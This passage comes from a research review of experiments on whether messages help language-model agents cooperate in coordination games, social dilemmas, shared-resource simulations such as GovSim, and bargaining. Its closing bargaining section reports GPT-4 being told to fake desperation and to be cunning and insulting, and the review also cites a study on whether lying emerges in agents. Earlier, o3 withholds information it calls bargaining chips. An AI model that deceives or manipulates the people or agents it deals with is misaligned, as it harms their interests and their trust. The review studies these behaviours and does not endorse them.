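| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
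| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

*Scores are shares of the tasks that the script completed.*

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed, and GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were able but unwilling to cooperate. The evidence is strongest for o3, which scored 95% when others' replies were automatic and described pieces of information as bargaining chips in its notes. Giving senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while explicit instructions to ask, share and submit raised it only to 63.

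Even so, o3 may have partly misunderstood the situation. In one note, it proposed waiting for replies before sending anything, to "retain what I need", although a sender loses nothing by sharing.

The evidence that o3-mini chose not to cooperate is weak. When nothing was automated, it answered 95% of requests and almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. Automating the requests cut its score from 50% to 17%, which is hard to explain by reluctance to share alone. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it could complete, down from 95%. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. The evidence on GPT-5-mini is more mixed. It answered only 45% of requests, but explicit instructions doubled its output and helped more than the bonus did, so it may not have understood what cooperating required.

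Free communication was therefore not enough for most of these models, for reasons that varied by model. More capable models also did not reliably perform better. For example, o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini, and the correlation between ability and performance across all eight models was close to zero, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### How firm is the coordination result?

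Messages can only help to the extent that agents fail to coordinate without them, and many models already coordinate well. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models and found that they often match or outperform people at coordinating without communication, by converging on options that stand out. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of one model that knew they were playing a copy. Without any messages, several models beat the equilibrium benchmark in most types of two-player game. They were much less reliable in teams, and the open-weight models fell below the benchmark in the Battle of the Sexes.

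This fits the gap between Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed and paired groups when there were no messages. Agents from the same family may have reasoned alike, even though the prompt didn't tell them who the others were. It also fits Lorè and colleagues' two-player Stag Hunt, in which messages raised cooperation from 71% to 89% on average but made almost no difference to the two models that already cooperated about 90% of the time.

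The evidence for messages is therefore strongest when agents agree on the best outcome but are too wary to attempt it. Messages very likely help mixed groups of the four 2024 models a lot, though the estimate of how much comes from one pilot of unknown length. GPT-4o's early defections are a reason not to assume that every model would benefit as much. When agents disagree about which outcome to aim for, a single exchange of messages has not reliably helped, and the evidence that longer discussion works comes from one model.

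## Do messages raise cooperation when each agent gains by defecting?

In a one-shot social dilemma, greater trust in the other player can't explain a rise in cooperation. Knowing what models do when they can't exchange messages helps in judging any such rise.

### Play without messages

Recent models mostly defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas once each, without messages, and told every agent to maximize its own points. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense.

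Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though it contributed nothing about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

In an earlier experiment, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than four conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a 15-round public goods game with seven agents, 20 tokens per agent per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without that option. They could not send messages. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and was a free rider, contributing 5 tokens or fewer, 69% of the time. The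 other, o1-preview, contributed 9.2 tokens on average and was a free rider 51% of the time. The conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and were never free riders.

Reasoning is at most part of the explanation. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed 9.3 to 12.6 tokens depending on how much reasoning the experimenters requested, and it never counted as a free rider at the medium setting. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning switched off. They speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that don't reason at length, on text from reasoning models.

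Cooperation also depends on the set-up. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and usually nothing in the *CoopEval* version. This may be because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave agents no goal, but their game also had more rounds and allowed punishment. A cooperation rate from one experiment is therefore a poor baseline for another, so a test of messages needs its own control games without messages.

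### What binding arrangements achieve

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around the same four dilemmas to see what would make models cooperate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

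A contract can remove the gain from defecting. Suppose both players accept a rule that a lone defector must give the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points, less than the 2 for cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5, more than the 1 for defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

A mediator is a program that players can let decide for them, with no payments involved. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing for oneself. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

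The other two arrangements, repetition and reputation, do not bind anyone. Under repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round. Under reputation, players change partners each round but see a record of the new partner's recent behavior. In one version, the record also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common in the population.

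| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain, equal mix of models | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can all sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, so the differences between them come from how these models played. Reputation did poorly partly because agents treated partners with no record better than partners who had just cooperated. The margin of error for repetition is ±14 percentage points, so its ranking below mediation is uncertain.

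Selection widens the gap between the unmodified games and those with repetition, mediators or contracts. In the unmodified games, it drives out the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, while in the others it drives out models that defect when cooperating would give them a higher payoff.

*CoopEval* does not test cheap talk. A promise is like a contract without the payment, so in a one-shot game a player still gains 1 point by defecting, unless it minds breaking its word. Repetition, however, achieved more than half of the possible gain without binding the players. The three experiments with messages below all use repeated games, so they test what messages add to repetition.

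### Small models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Lorè and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 19,200 ten-round games. They tested four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four cooperated more when they could exchange a sentence before each round.

| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Payoff per round without | Payoff per round with |
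|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 90.5% | 1.98 | 2.87 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3% | 75.6% | 2.17 | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8% | 82.3% | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 79.8% | 2.61 | 2.74 |

Across the four models, both agents cooperated in an average of 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them. Mutual defection fell from 25% to 8%. Rounds in which one agent defected against a cooperator also became less common, but still made up about a fifth of rounds with messages.

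Qwen and Granite strongly affect the averages, and their baselines are unusual because both models mostly alternated between A and B when they had no messages. The gains of about 10 points for Gemma and Falcon are probably a better guide to how messages affect a model that doesn't alternate in this way.

Cooperation also rose in the three games with different incentives, which is another reason to be careful about treating these gains as a solution to the dilemma.

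| Game | Rise in cooperation | Share of the remaining gap closed | Rise in rounds where both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 23.5 points | 57% | 30.1 points |
| Snowdrift | 22.9 points | 60% | 27.0 points |
| Stag Hunt | 18.5 points | 63% | 26.6 points |
| Harmony | 19.4 points | 66% | 25.9 points |

In Harmony, A earns more whatever the partner does, so messages should make no difference to models that respond to incentives. Yet the models chose A only 70% of the time without messages and 90% with them. Models that pick the worse action this often aren't weighing payoffs reliably, so their cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not be a decision to give up a gain. Cooperation rose by the most percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because it started lower there. Relative to the room for improvement, messages had less effect there than in the other games,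 as theory would suggest, but only slightly.

These models played A much more often when the prompts included a message stage, and they earned more as a result, but the results don't establish whether the partner's words were responsible.

### Steadier play is not the same as more cooperation

Lorè and colleagues were mainly interested in stability. Their headline result is that the average switching rate fell from 63.8% to 18.9% across all models, games and stories. Of the 96 combinations, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and five became significantly less steady. The five exceptions all involve stories about friends or colleagues:

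- Falcon, playing a friend, in Snowdrift and Harmony
- Gemma, playing a friend, in the Stag Hunt and Harmony
- Gemma, playing a colleague, in the Stag Hunt

The exceptions all come from other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 21 of the 24 combinations became steadier, and the other three showed no clear change.

Steadier play can even mean less cooperation. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma alternate in step between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 2 points per round. If messages led both to settle on defection, their switching rate would fall from 100% to zero, but their cooperation rate would also fall, from 50% to zero, and their payoff would drop to 1 point per round. The agents in this experiment mostly settled on cooperation instead, but we could not have learned that from the switching rate alone. In the Stag Hunt, Gemma's switching rate fell by 5 percentage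 points, while its cooperation rate, already about 91%, hardly changed.

The same caution applies to an earlier paper from the group, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), which used the same four models and six stories but only the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each combination of model and story, they calculated the average cooperation rate in each of the ten rounds, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and measured how far the averages strayed from it. With messages, the averages stayed significantly closer to the curve in 17 of the 24 combinations and strayed significantly further in none.

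A population that never cooperates would get a perfect score on this measure, because its averages would lie on a flat line at zero. The measure can also miss unstable agents, because constant switching cancels out in the average if half the agents switch to cooperating whenever the other half switch to defecting. The later paper avoids this problem by following individual agents.

Lorè and Heydari state this priority openly, arguing that a system on a predictable course can be corrected even if the course is bad. They also found that messages don't always make behavior steadier. At temperature zero, Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady in every story without messages, but adding messages made both less steady in the story about friends. In some networks of 50 agents, Qwen and Gemma were less steady with one-word messages than with none.

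### Public goods with punishment

Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to a four-player public goods game in which players could punish each other. After seeing everyone's contributions, a player could spend tokens to reduce another's payoff by 3 per token. The researchers told players in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds.

A credible threat of punishment can make it in a player's own interest to contribute. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off than if they had contributed them, but the others can wipe out that gain by spending 4 tokens between them. However, punishing uses up the punisher's own tokens, so each player would rather leave it to someone else.

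Madmoun and Lahlou ran the game with two multipliers. The last column gives each player's calculated payoff over ten rounds at the reported contribution rate, assuming no punishment.

| Multiplier | Messages | Contributions | Reported payoff | Ten rounds without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 | 257.6 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 | 285.2 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 | 530.0 |
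| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 | 800.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions by almost half but lowered payoffs by nearly a third. Taken at face value, the figures mean that punishment cost each player about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Four players who contributed nothing and punished nobody would have ended with 200 tokens each, more than players got with or without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou say payoffs fell because agents who signaled cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

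At 4.0, each token returns its full value to the contributor, as in the version of this game with GPT-4o, so there is no dilemma. The rise to 100% is therefore evidence about whether agents contribute when they lose nothing by doing so.

The reported payoff of 480 tokens is the same as in the GPT-4o version, and it again fits six rounds of full contributions instead of the stated ten. Ten rounds would yield 480 only if each player in both sets of games lost exactly 320 tokens to punishment, even though everyone contributed everything. The games without messages can't have lasted only six rounds, because six rounds with 55% contributions pay at most 318 tokens, less than the reported 457.9.

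The simplest explanation is that games with messages lasted six rounds and games without them lasted ten. The paper is also inconsistent about the length of an earlier public goods stage, which it describes as having three rounds, although its sample of the lessons given to agents refers to six.

If the same mismatch affected the games with a multiplier of 1.6, the main conclusion about payoffs would reverse. Dividing 184.4 by ten rounds gives 18.4 tokens per round without messages, and dividing 127.5 by six gives 21.3 with them. Punishment would then cost about 7.3 tokens per round in both conditions, with no sign that messages led to more of it. The published figures don't show whether the mismatch occurred in these games, but they make the reported fall in payoffs doubtful.

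The rise in contributions from 48% to 71% is less affected by the problem because contributions are measured as a rate. The rise could still be somewhat inflated, since agents often stopped contributing in the last round and a shorter game might leave out other late declines. Madmoun and Lahlou don't say how many games they ran for this comparison. In their main experiment, the same four models averaged 211.7 tokens in the same game without messages, 27 more than in this comparison, so results also vary noticeably between sets of games.

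### Larger models in a security dilemma

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested larger models in a game about war. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual restraint is second best, mutual attack is third, and being the only one attacked is worst. This ranking is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but any attack ends the game. The agents were not told how many periods there would be, and the software stopped the game after ten.

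In one condition, agents could also post public messages, which both agents saw in later periods. Each model played 20 games per condition, for 80 games without messaging and 80 with it.

| Model | Games ending in war, no channel | Games ending in war, with channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% |

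The falls in wars for Gemini and GPT-5 Mini are too large to be likely by chance, even with 20 games per cell. GPT-5's fall is only one game, and Sonnet had no wars even without messages. The channel's effect on Gemini and GPT-5 Mini is hard to explain, because nearly all the wars began in the first period, before either agent had read a message.

The channel mostly reduced mutual attacks, which fell from 27 games to 7. Attacks by only one agent stayed about as common, at 25 games without the channel and 27 with it. With Sonnet's games excluded, an agent that held back was still less likely to be attacked, with the chance falling from 61% without the channel to 34% with it.

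The strength of the dilemma depends on how an agent interprets the payoffs. The prompt ranks the outcomes but gives no numbers and doesn't say whether payoffs add up over time. If they do, attacking a peaceful partner gives up all later periods of peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 points per period, a lone attack is worth 5, and another period follows with probability *δ*. Holding back forever against a partner who does the same earns 3/(1 − *δ*), which is 5 or more if *δ* is at least 0.4. An agent that expects an attack still does better to attack. Under this reading, the repeated game resembles a Stag Hunt, and reassurance can help.

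The agents' private notes contain both readings. Sonnet described attacking as exchanging "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes for a single best outcome". GPT-5 focused on the current period and noted that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In some games, GPT-5 publicly proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period in advance, but almost half of its public messages argued for attacking or announced an attack.

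When Chupilkin told agents that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, including Sonnet's. Agents often reasoned backward from the last period. This condition had no message channel, so the experiment did not test whether messages could prevent war when agents know which period is the last.

### Which games and which models

None of the three experiments adds messages to a dilemma that agents play only once. Recent models defect most consistently in these one-shot dilemmas, and theory predicts that messages have the least effect there, so the gains in repeated games are no reason to expect similar gains in one-shot games.

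In repeated games with no announced end, where theory allows for talk to help, cooperation was higher with messages in both experiments. But the increase in cooperation in Harmony and the timing of the wars suggest that something besides the partner's words affected behavior. Contributions also rose in the public goods game, even though it had a known end. Self-interest alone is a less likely explanation there, although the threat of punishment may have helped. The evidence that contributions rose is stronger than the evidence that anyone was worse off as a result.

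Results differ between models at least as much as between games. Among the small models, messages raised cooperation most in the two that cooperated least without them, though their alternating play exaggerates the contrast. Among the larger models, low cooperation without messages did not predict a large gain. GPT-5 had the most room to improve but barely changed. Gemini went to war almost as often as GPT-5 without messages, but avoided war in half of its games with them.

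## Does discussion help agents preserve a shared resource?

In a commons game, what agents take in one round determines what is left for the next, so a group that takes too much early may never get the chance to do better. Several commons experiments with language models build on GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). GovSim's agents discuss freely every month, and according to the paper, this discussion helps them cooperate.

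### One month in the fishery

In GovSim's main scenario, five copies of one model fish the same lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and the software carries out all five choices at once.
2. A moderator, called the mayor, tells the group how much each agent caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat, and each writes down what it wants to remember.
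4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. The prompt gives agents the goal of maximizing their income over many months but doesn't specify a final month.

Suppose the lake is full and the group catches *H* tons. The remaining 100 − *H* tons double, so the lake is full again next month if 2(100 − *H*) ≥ 100. The largest sustainable catch is therefore 50 tons, or 10 per agent, which gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If every agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock at the start of each month goes from 100 to 80 to 40, and the third catch empties the lake, leaving each agent with a total of 32 tons.

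The fishery is also a social dilemma. If one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10, the next month starts with 80 tons, and the group must limit itself to 30 tons (6 each) to refill the lake. Over the two months, the greedy agent comes out 6 tons ahead, while the other four each lose 4 tons.

Agents make their first catch before their first discussion, so discussion can't help a group that empties the lake with that catch. Groups of Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku agents did this in every run.

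### The 2024 comparison

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by removing it for four models, each of which had survived the full year in more than 10% of its runs with discussion. They also used two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. The table shows the average number of months survived.

| Model | Fishery, talk | Fishery, no talk | Pasture, talk | Pasture, no talk | Pollution, talk | Pollution, no talk |
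|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

In the fishery, no model survived longer with discussion. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B survived longer without it, although results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Across the three scenarios, survival was longer with discussion in five of the twelve comparisons, shorter in five and equal in two.

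Across all runs combined, groups without discussion survived about one month less (*p* = 0.109) and caught about 4 tons less per agent (*p* = 0.398). These results don't establish that discussion helps groups survive, but they don't rule it out either, especially as the average combines large gains for some models with losses for others. Catches were also 4 percentage points less equal without discussion (*p* < 0.001).

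The choice of models biases the comparison in favor of discussion. Piatti and colleagues picked models that had done well with discussion and reused those runs as the discussion condition, so any runs that went well by luck inflate its results.

The stronger evidence is that over-use was lower with discussion. Over-use is the percentage of decisions in which an agent takes more than its share of the sustainable catch. For GPT-4o in the fishery, it was 0.35% with discussion and 31.67% without. The groups without discussion still survived because one agent's excess does no lasting harm if others take less or the stock has time to recover. GPT-4-turbo's over-use was 0.51% with discussion and 11.33% without. Across all models and scenarios, Piatti and colleagues report that over-use was 22% higher without discussion (*p* < 0.001).

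That pooled figure is doubtful, because decisions seem to have been counted differently in the two conditions. A fishery that collapses in the first month involves only five decisions, so over-use in that run should be a multiple of 20%. But with discussion, Claude 3 Haiku's over-use in such runs was always 35.71%, which is 5 out of 14. The nine extra entries were probably chat messages. Without discussion, the figures match the true number of decisions. For example, GPT-4o's 31.67% is 95 out of 300.

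If so, adding a discussion would lower the reported over-use even if no agent changed its catch. GPT-4o's result in the fishery would still hold, since even tripling 0.35% leaves it near 1%. But this problem could account for the whole pooled difference. Over-use averages about 24% across the twelve cases with discussion and 45% across those without, so doubling the first figure would erase the gap.

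In the pollution scenario, Claude 3 Opus's river collapsed in the first month of every run with discussion, before any agent had sent a message, but lasted almost four months without discussion. The content of the messages can't explain this difference. It might be due to different wording in the prompts, the expectation of a later discussion, or chance.

### Talk comes bundled with monitoring

Discussion in GovSim begins with the mayor's report of every agent's catch. An agent that knows the others will see its catch may hold back even if no one promises anything, and an agent that sees the others taking 10 tons has a reason to take 10 itself. GovSim has a setting that withholds the report, but Piatti and colleagues didn't use it in their 2024 comparison to separate the effect of the report from that of the conversation. They also don't say whether agents still received the report without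 discussion. If they didn't, the comparison removed both conversation and monitoring.

Disclosing agents' contributions can increase them substantially. In a public goods game in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents contributed about 60% of their money when contributions were visible and about 35% when they were hidden. With only five simulations of each version, the size of the effect is uncertain.

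Separating the two would take four versions of the fishery:

| | Catches revealed | Catches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Discussion** | Talk and monitoring | Talk alone |
| **No discussion** | Monitoring alone | Neither |

Comparing the two versions in the left column shows the effect of talk among agents that can already monitor each other. The right column shows whether talk still helps when they can't, and the bottom row shows the effect of monitoring without talk. A year-long GPT-4o run cost about $5 at April 2024 prices, so five runs of each version would have cost around $100.

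### What agents say and whether they keep to it

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every message into one of eight types, which they grouped into negotiation, information and relational talk (such as making excuses or punishing someone). The main text reports 54% negotiation, 45% information and 1% relational talk. The introduction reports 62% negotiation, which matches the average of the detailed results, where information averages 36%. One of the researchers checked 100 messages and agreed with the model's choice of type on 72% of them.

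The mix of message types varied widely between models. About 80% of GPT-4o's messages were negotiation in all three scenarios, compared with 20% of Qwen-110B's in the pasture scenario. These categories are a poor guide to how often agents made commitments, because proposing a solution counts as information. A suggestion that everyone catch at most 10 tons could be classed as either information or negotiation.

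In most conversations, agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable level. GPT-4-turbo was often more cautious than necessary. In one exchange, an agent proposed a group limit of 40 tons when 50 would have been safe. GPT-4o's groups also left a lot of fish uncaught. With discussion, its agents averaged 71 of a possible 120 tons each over the year.

Piatti and colleagues don't report how often agents kept to an agreed limit in the next harvest. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had very low over-use in the fishery, which suggests that they mostly did. Measuring this directly would require extracting each agreed limit from the chat and comparing it with the catches that followed. That comparison is easier in commons games where agents announce a specific catch.

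A test with a greedy newcomer gives mixed evidence. After three months, an agent joined whose prompt said it cared only about money and was willing to break rules. In one fishery example, it caught 40 tons, the others objected, and it caught less in later months. It could also see the stock falling, so it may have cut its catch for that reason rather than because of the objections. All the fishery groups survived the year, but none did in the pasture or pollution scenarios.

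### Later work with GovSim

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with discussion in every run. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again survived all twelve months, and the smaller models again collapsed within two. This confirms the benchmark's results but doesn't retest the effect of discussion.

Curvo and colleagues' experiments with mixed groups come closer to answering this question. GPT-4o-mini, playing only with copies of itself, emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the discussion, and the group survived the year in every run. In one conversation, after catching 20 tons, it agreed to take 10 if everyone else did. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the group survived in only one run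 in three. They conclude that models can influence each other through communication. That is plausible, but there was no control group without discussion, and GPT-4o-mini may have been copying the catches it saw in the mayor's report.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also kept the discussion fixed, but added statements to the prompt about how much the agents liked each other, trusted each other's statements or were open to each other's proposals. In three-agent groups, positive statements clearly led to better management of the resource than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But describing the relations as neutral gave worse results than leaving them out in 11 of 12. A few apparently harmless sentences in a prompt can therefore change how agents treat a shared resource, so any comparison in which adding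 discussion also changes the instructions calls for caution.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed discussion from every game but let agents see past catches. Their agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much newer model than those in the 2024 comparison. Groups survived an average of 3.2 months across the three scenarios with an ordinary reasoning prompt. They survived 10.2 months with a prompt that told each agent to work out from the rules how the group should divide the resource and take only its own share. Hiding the other agents' past catches made no significant difference with the second prompt.

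Agents can therefore preserve a commons without talking if their instructions lead them to the right division. Piatti and colleagues had found something similar in games with discussion. Telling agents the largest catch that everyone could safely take raised survival by about four months on average, and Llama-3-70B's survival in the fishery rose from one month to twelve. Discussion may help partly by providing this number. Yuan and colleagues didn't run a version with discussion, though, so their results can't show what it would have added.

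### Newer experiments that vary communication

In the clearest recent comparison, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón et al., 2025), GPT-4 agents picked apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained on a tree, and a tree that lost its last apple disappeared. A programmed player always overharvested, and the software removed apples at random up to three times per game. In one condition, agents could send messages of up to 50 words at every step.

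Groups with messages left more apples and trees, and they coped better with losses at every level of disruption, although they still did badly in the harshest games. This is better evidence than the GovSim comparison that communication can protect a resource, because agents could see the same area around them with or without messages. But each agent saw only part of the orchard, so agents could also use messages to help each other by reporting what was happening elsewhere. Groups of people gained much less from talking, mainly because they already did well without it.

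Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, varied monitoring and announcements separately. Their agents built up industry and armies, attacked each other and drew on a shared biosphere. Letting agents see their neighbors' resources led to more attacks but preserved more of the biosphere. Letting them declare their next attack lowered the risk of extinction without reducing conflict. The declarations did not cover use of the biosphere.

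Two other recent commons experiments don't test cheap talk. In *The Energy Society* (2026), discussion uses up the energy that agents need to stay active. Removing discussion helped agents survive, but they collided more often by choosing the same job. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), an extension of GovSim, agents hold a discussion, then write binding rules and vote on them. They sometimes write rules that would save the group and then vote them down.

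Who can see a message may also matter. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports on a game in which agents contribute to a common fund instead of harvesting from one. Average cooperation was 59% without communication, 70% with only private messages and 92% with public messages. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). GovSim's discussions are always public, so its results may not carry over to agents that make deals in private.

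## What do non-binding statements do in bargaining and price-setting?

When two agents bargain, only some of what they write is cheap talk. An offer to sell at $50 becomes binding once the buyer accepts it, and the software then calculates both payoffs from that price. Claims about costs or budgets, threats to walk away and statements such as "this is my final offer" are not binding. Most messages in the games discussed so far were about what the sender would do, but many bargaining messages are about private facts. If the other agent believes them, they can therefore affect both whether the agents reach a deal and how they split the gain from it.

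### How talk can create and divide a surplus

Suppose a seller will accept any price of at least $40 for an item. The buyer's limit is either $60 or $90, and the seller considers these equally likely. As in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the seller's payoff is the price minus the seller's limit, the buyer's payoff is the buyer's limit minus the price, and both get nothing if there is no deal. If they trade, their payoffs add up to a surplus of $20 when the buyer's limit is $60 and $50 when it is $90, and the price determines only how they divide it.

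Suppose also that the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without talk, asking $90 is better for the seller than asking $60, because it earns $50 half the time ($25 on average) instead of a certain $20. But a buyer with the $60 limit then leaves, and the $20 surplus from that trade is lost.

If the buyer can state a limit first, the average payoffs depend on whether the claim is honest and whether the seller believes it:

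| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Honest claims, believed | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| Both types of buyer claim $60, believed | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| Both types of buyer claim $60, ignored | $25 | $0 | $25 |

When the seller believes what buyers say about their limits, surplus rises by $10 on average because the buyer with the lower limit can now trade. A false claim by the buyer with the higher limit adds no surplus but moves $30 from the seller to that buyer. A seller who expects false claims has no reason to believe the claim, so the extra surplus disappears. A false claim can also prevent a deal, for example if a buyer claims a limit below $40 and the seller gives up.

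Talk can do more to create a surplus when agents negotiate over several issues. If the buyer cares most about early delivery and the seller cares most about price, telling each other so can lead to a deal that is better for both.

### Deals with and without words

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early platform for bargaining between models. In one game, the seller valued an item at 40 and the buyer at 60, and neither knew the other's value. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 mostly settled below 50, so buyers usually got more than half of the 20-point surplus. GPT-4 paid 41 on average as a buyer, which gave it 19 of the 20 points.

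Bianchi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to fake desperation, which raised its payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. When they told it to be cunning and insulting in a game about splitting $100, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff hardly changed, because more negotiations failed. These instructions may have changed the agent's offers as well as its words, and the experiments compared different ways of talking rather than comparing talk with silence.

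Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared bargaining through free-text messages with bargaining through numerical offers alone. A seller who makes a product for $30 per unit negotiates with a buyer who resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations with free text and 2,160 with numbers only.

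| Outcome | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the possible surplus achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 53.5% | 54.8% |

Messages helped a little on average, and two models accounted for almost nine tenths of the benefit. Without messages, the share of the surplus achieved fell from 84.6% to 74.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 96.1% to 85.7% for Qwen3-32B. The other seven models averaged 96.9% with messages and 96.5% without. The most capable model from each company reached agreement every time, with or without messages, which left little for messages to improve.

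The buyer's average share changed little overall, but it changed more for some models, and in opposite directions. Removing messages raised it from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, but lowered it by about 4 to 6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other five models showed no detectable change. Talk can therefore favor either side, depending on the model. The GPT-4o-mini result may reflect poor arithmetic more than persuasion, since 36% of its agreements with messages lost money for one of the parties. Because both sides always had the same channel, the results don't show whether an agent that can talk would do better against one that can't.

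Other information in the prompt affected the split of the surplus more. Agents were told how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with delay. Buyers got 40% of the surplus when their own payoff shrank much faster than the seller's, and 71% when the seller's shrank much faster.

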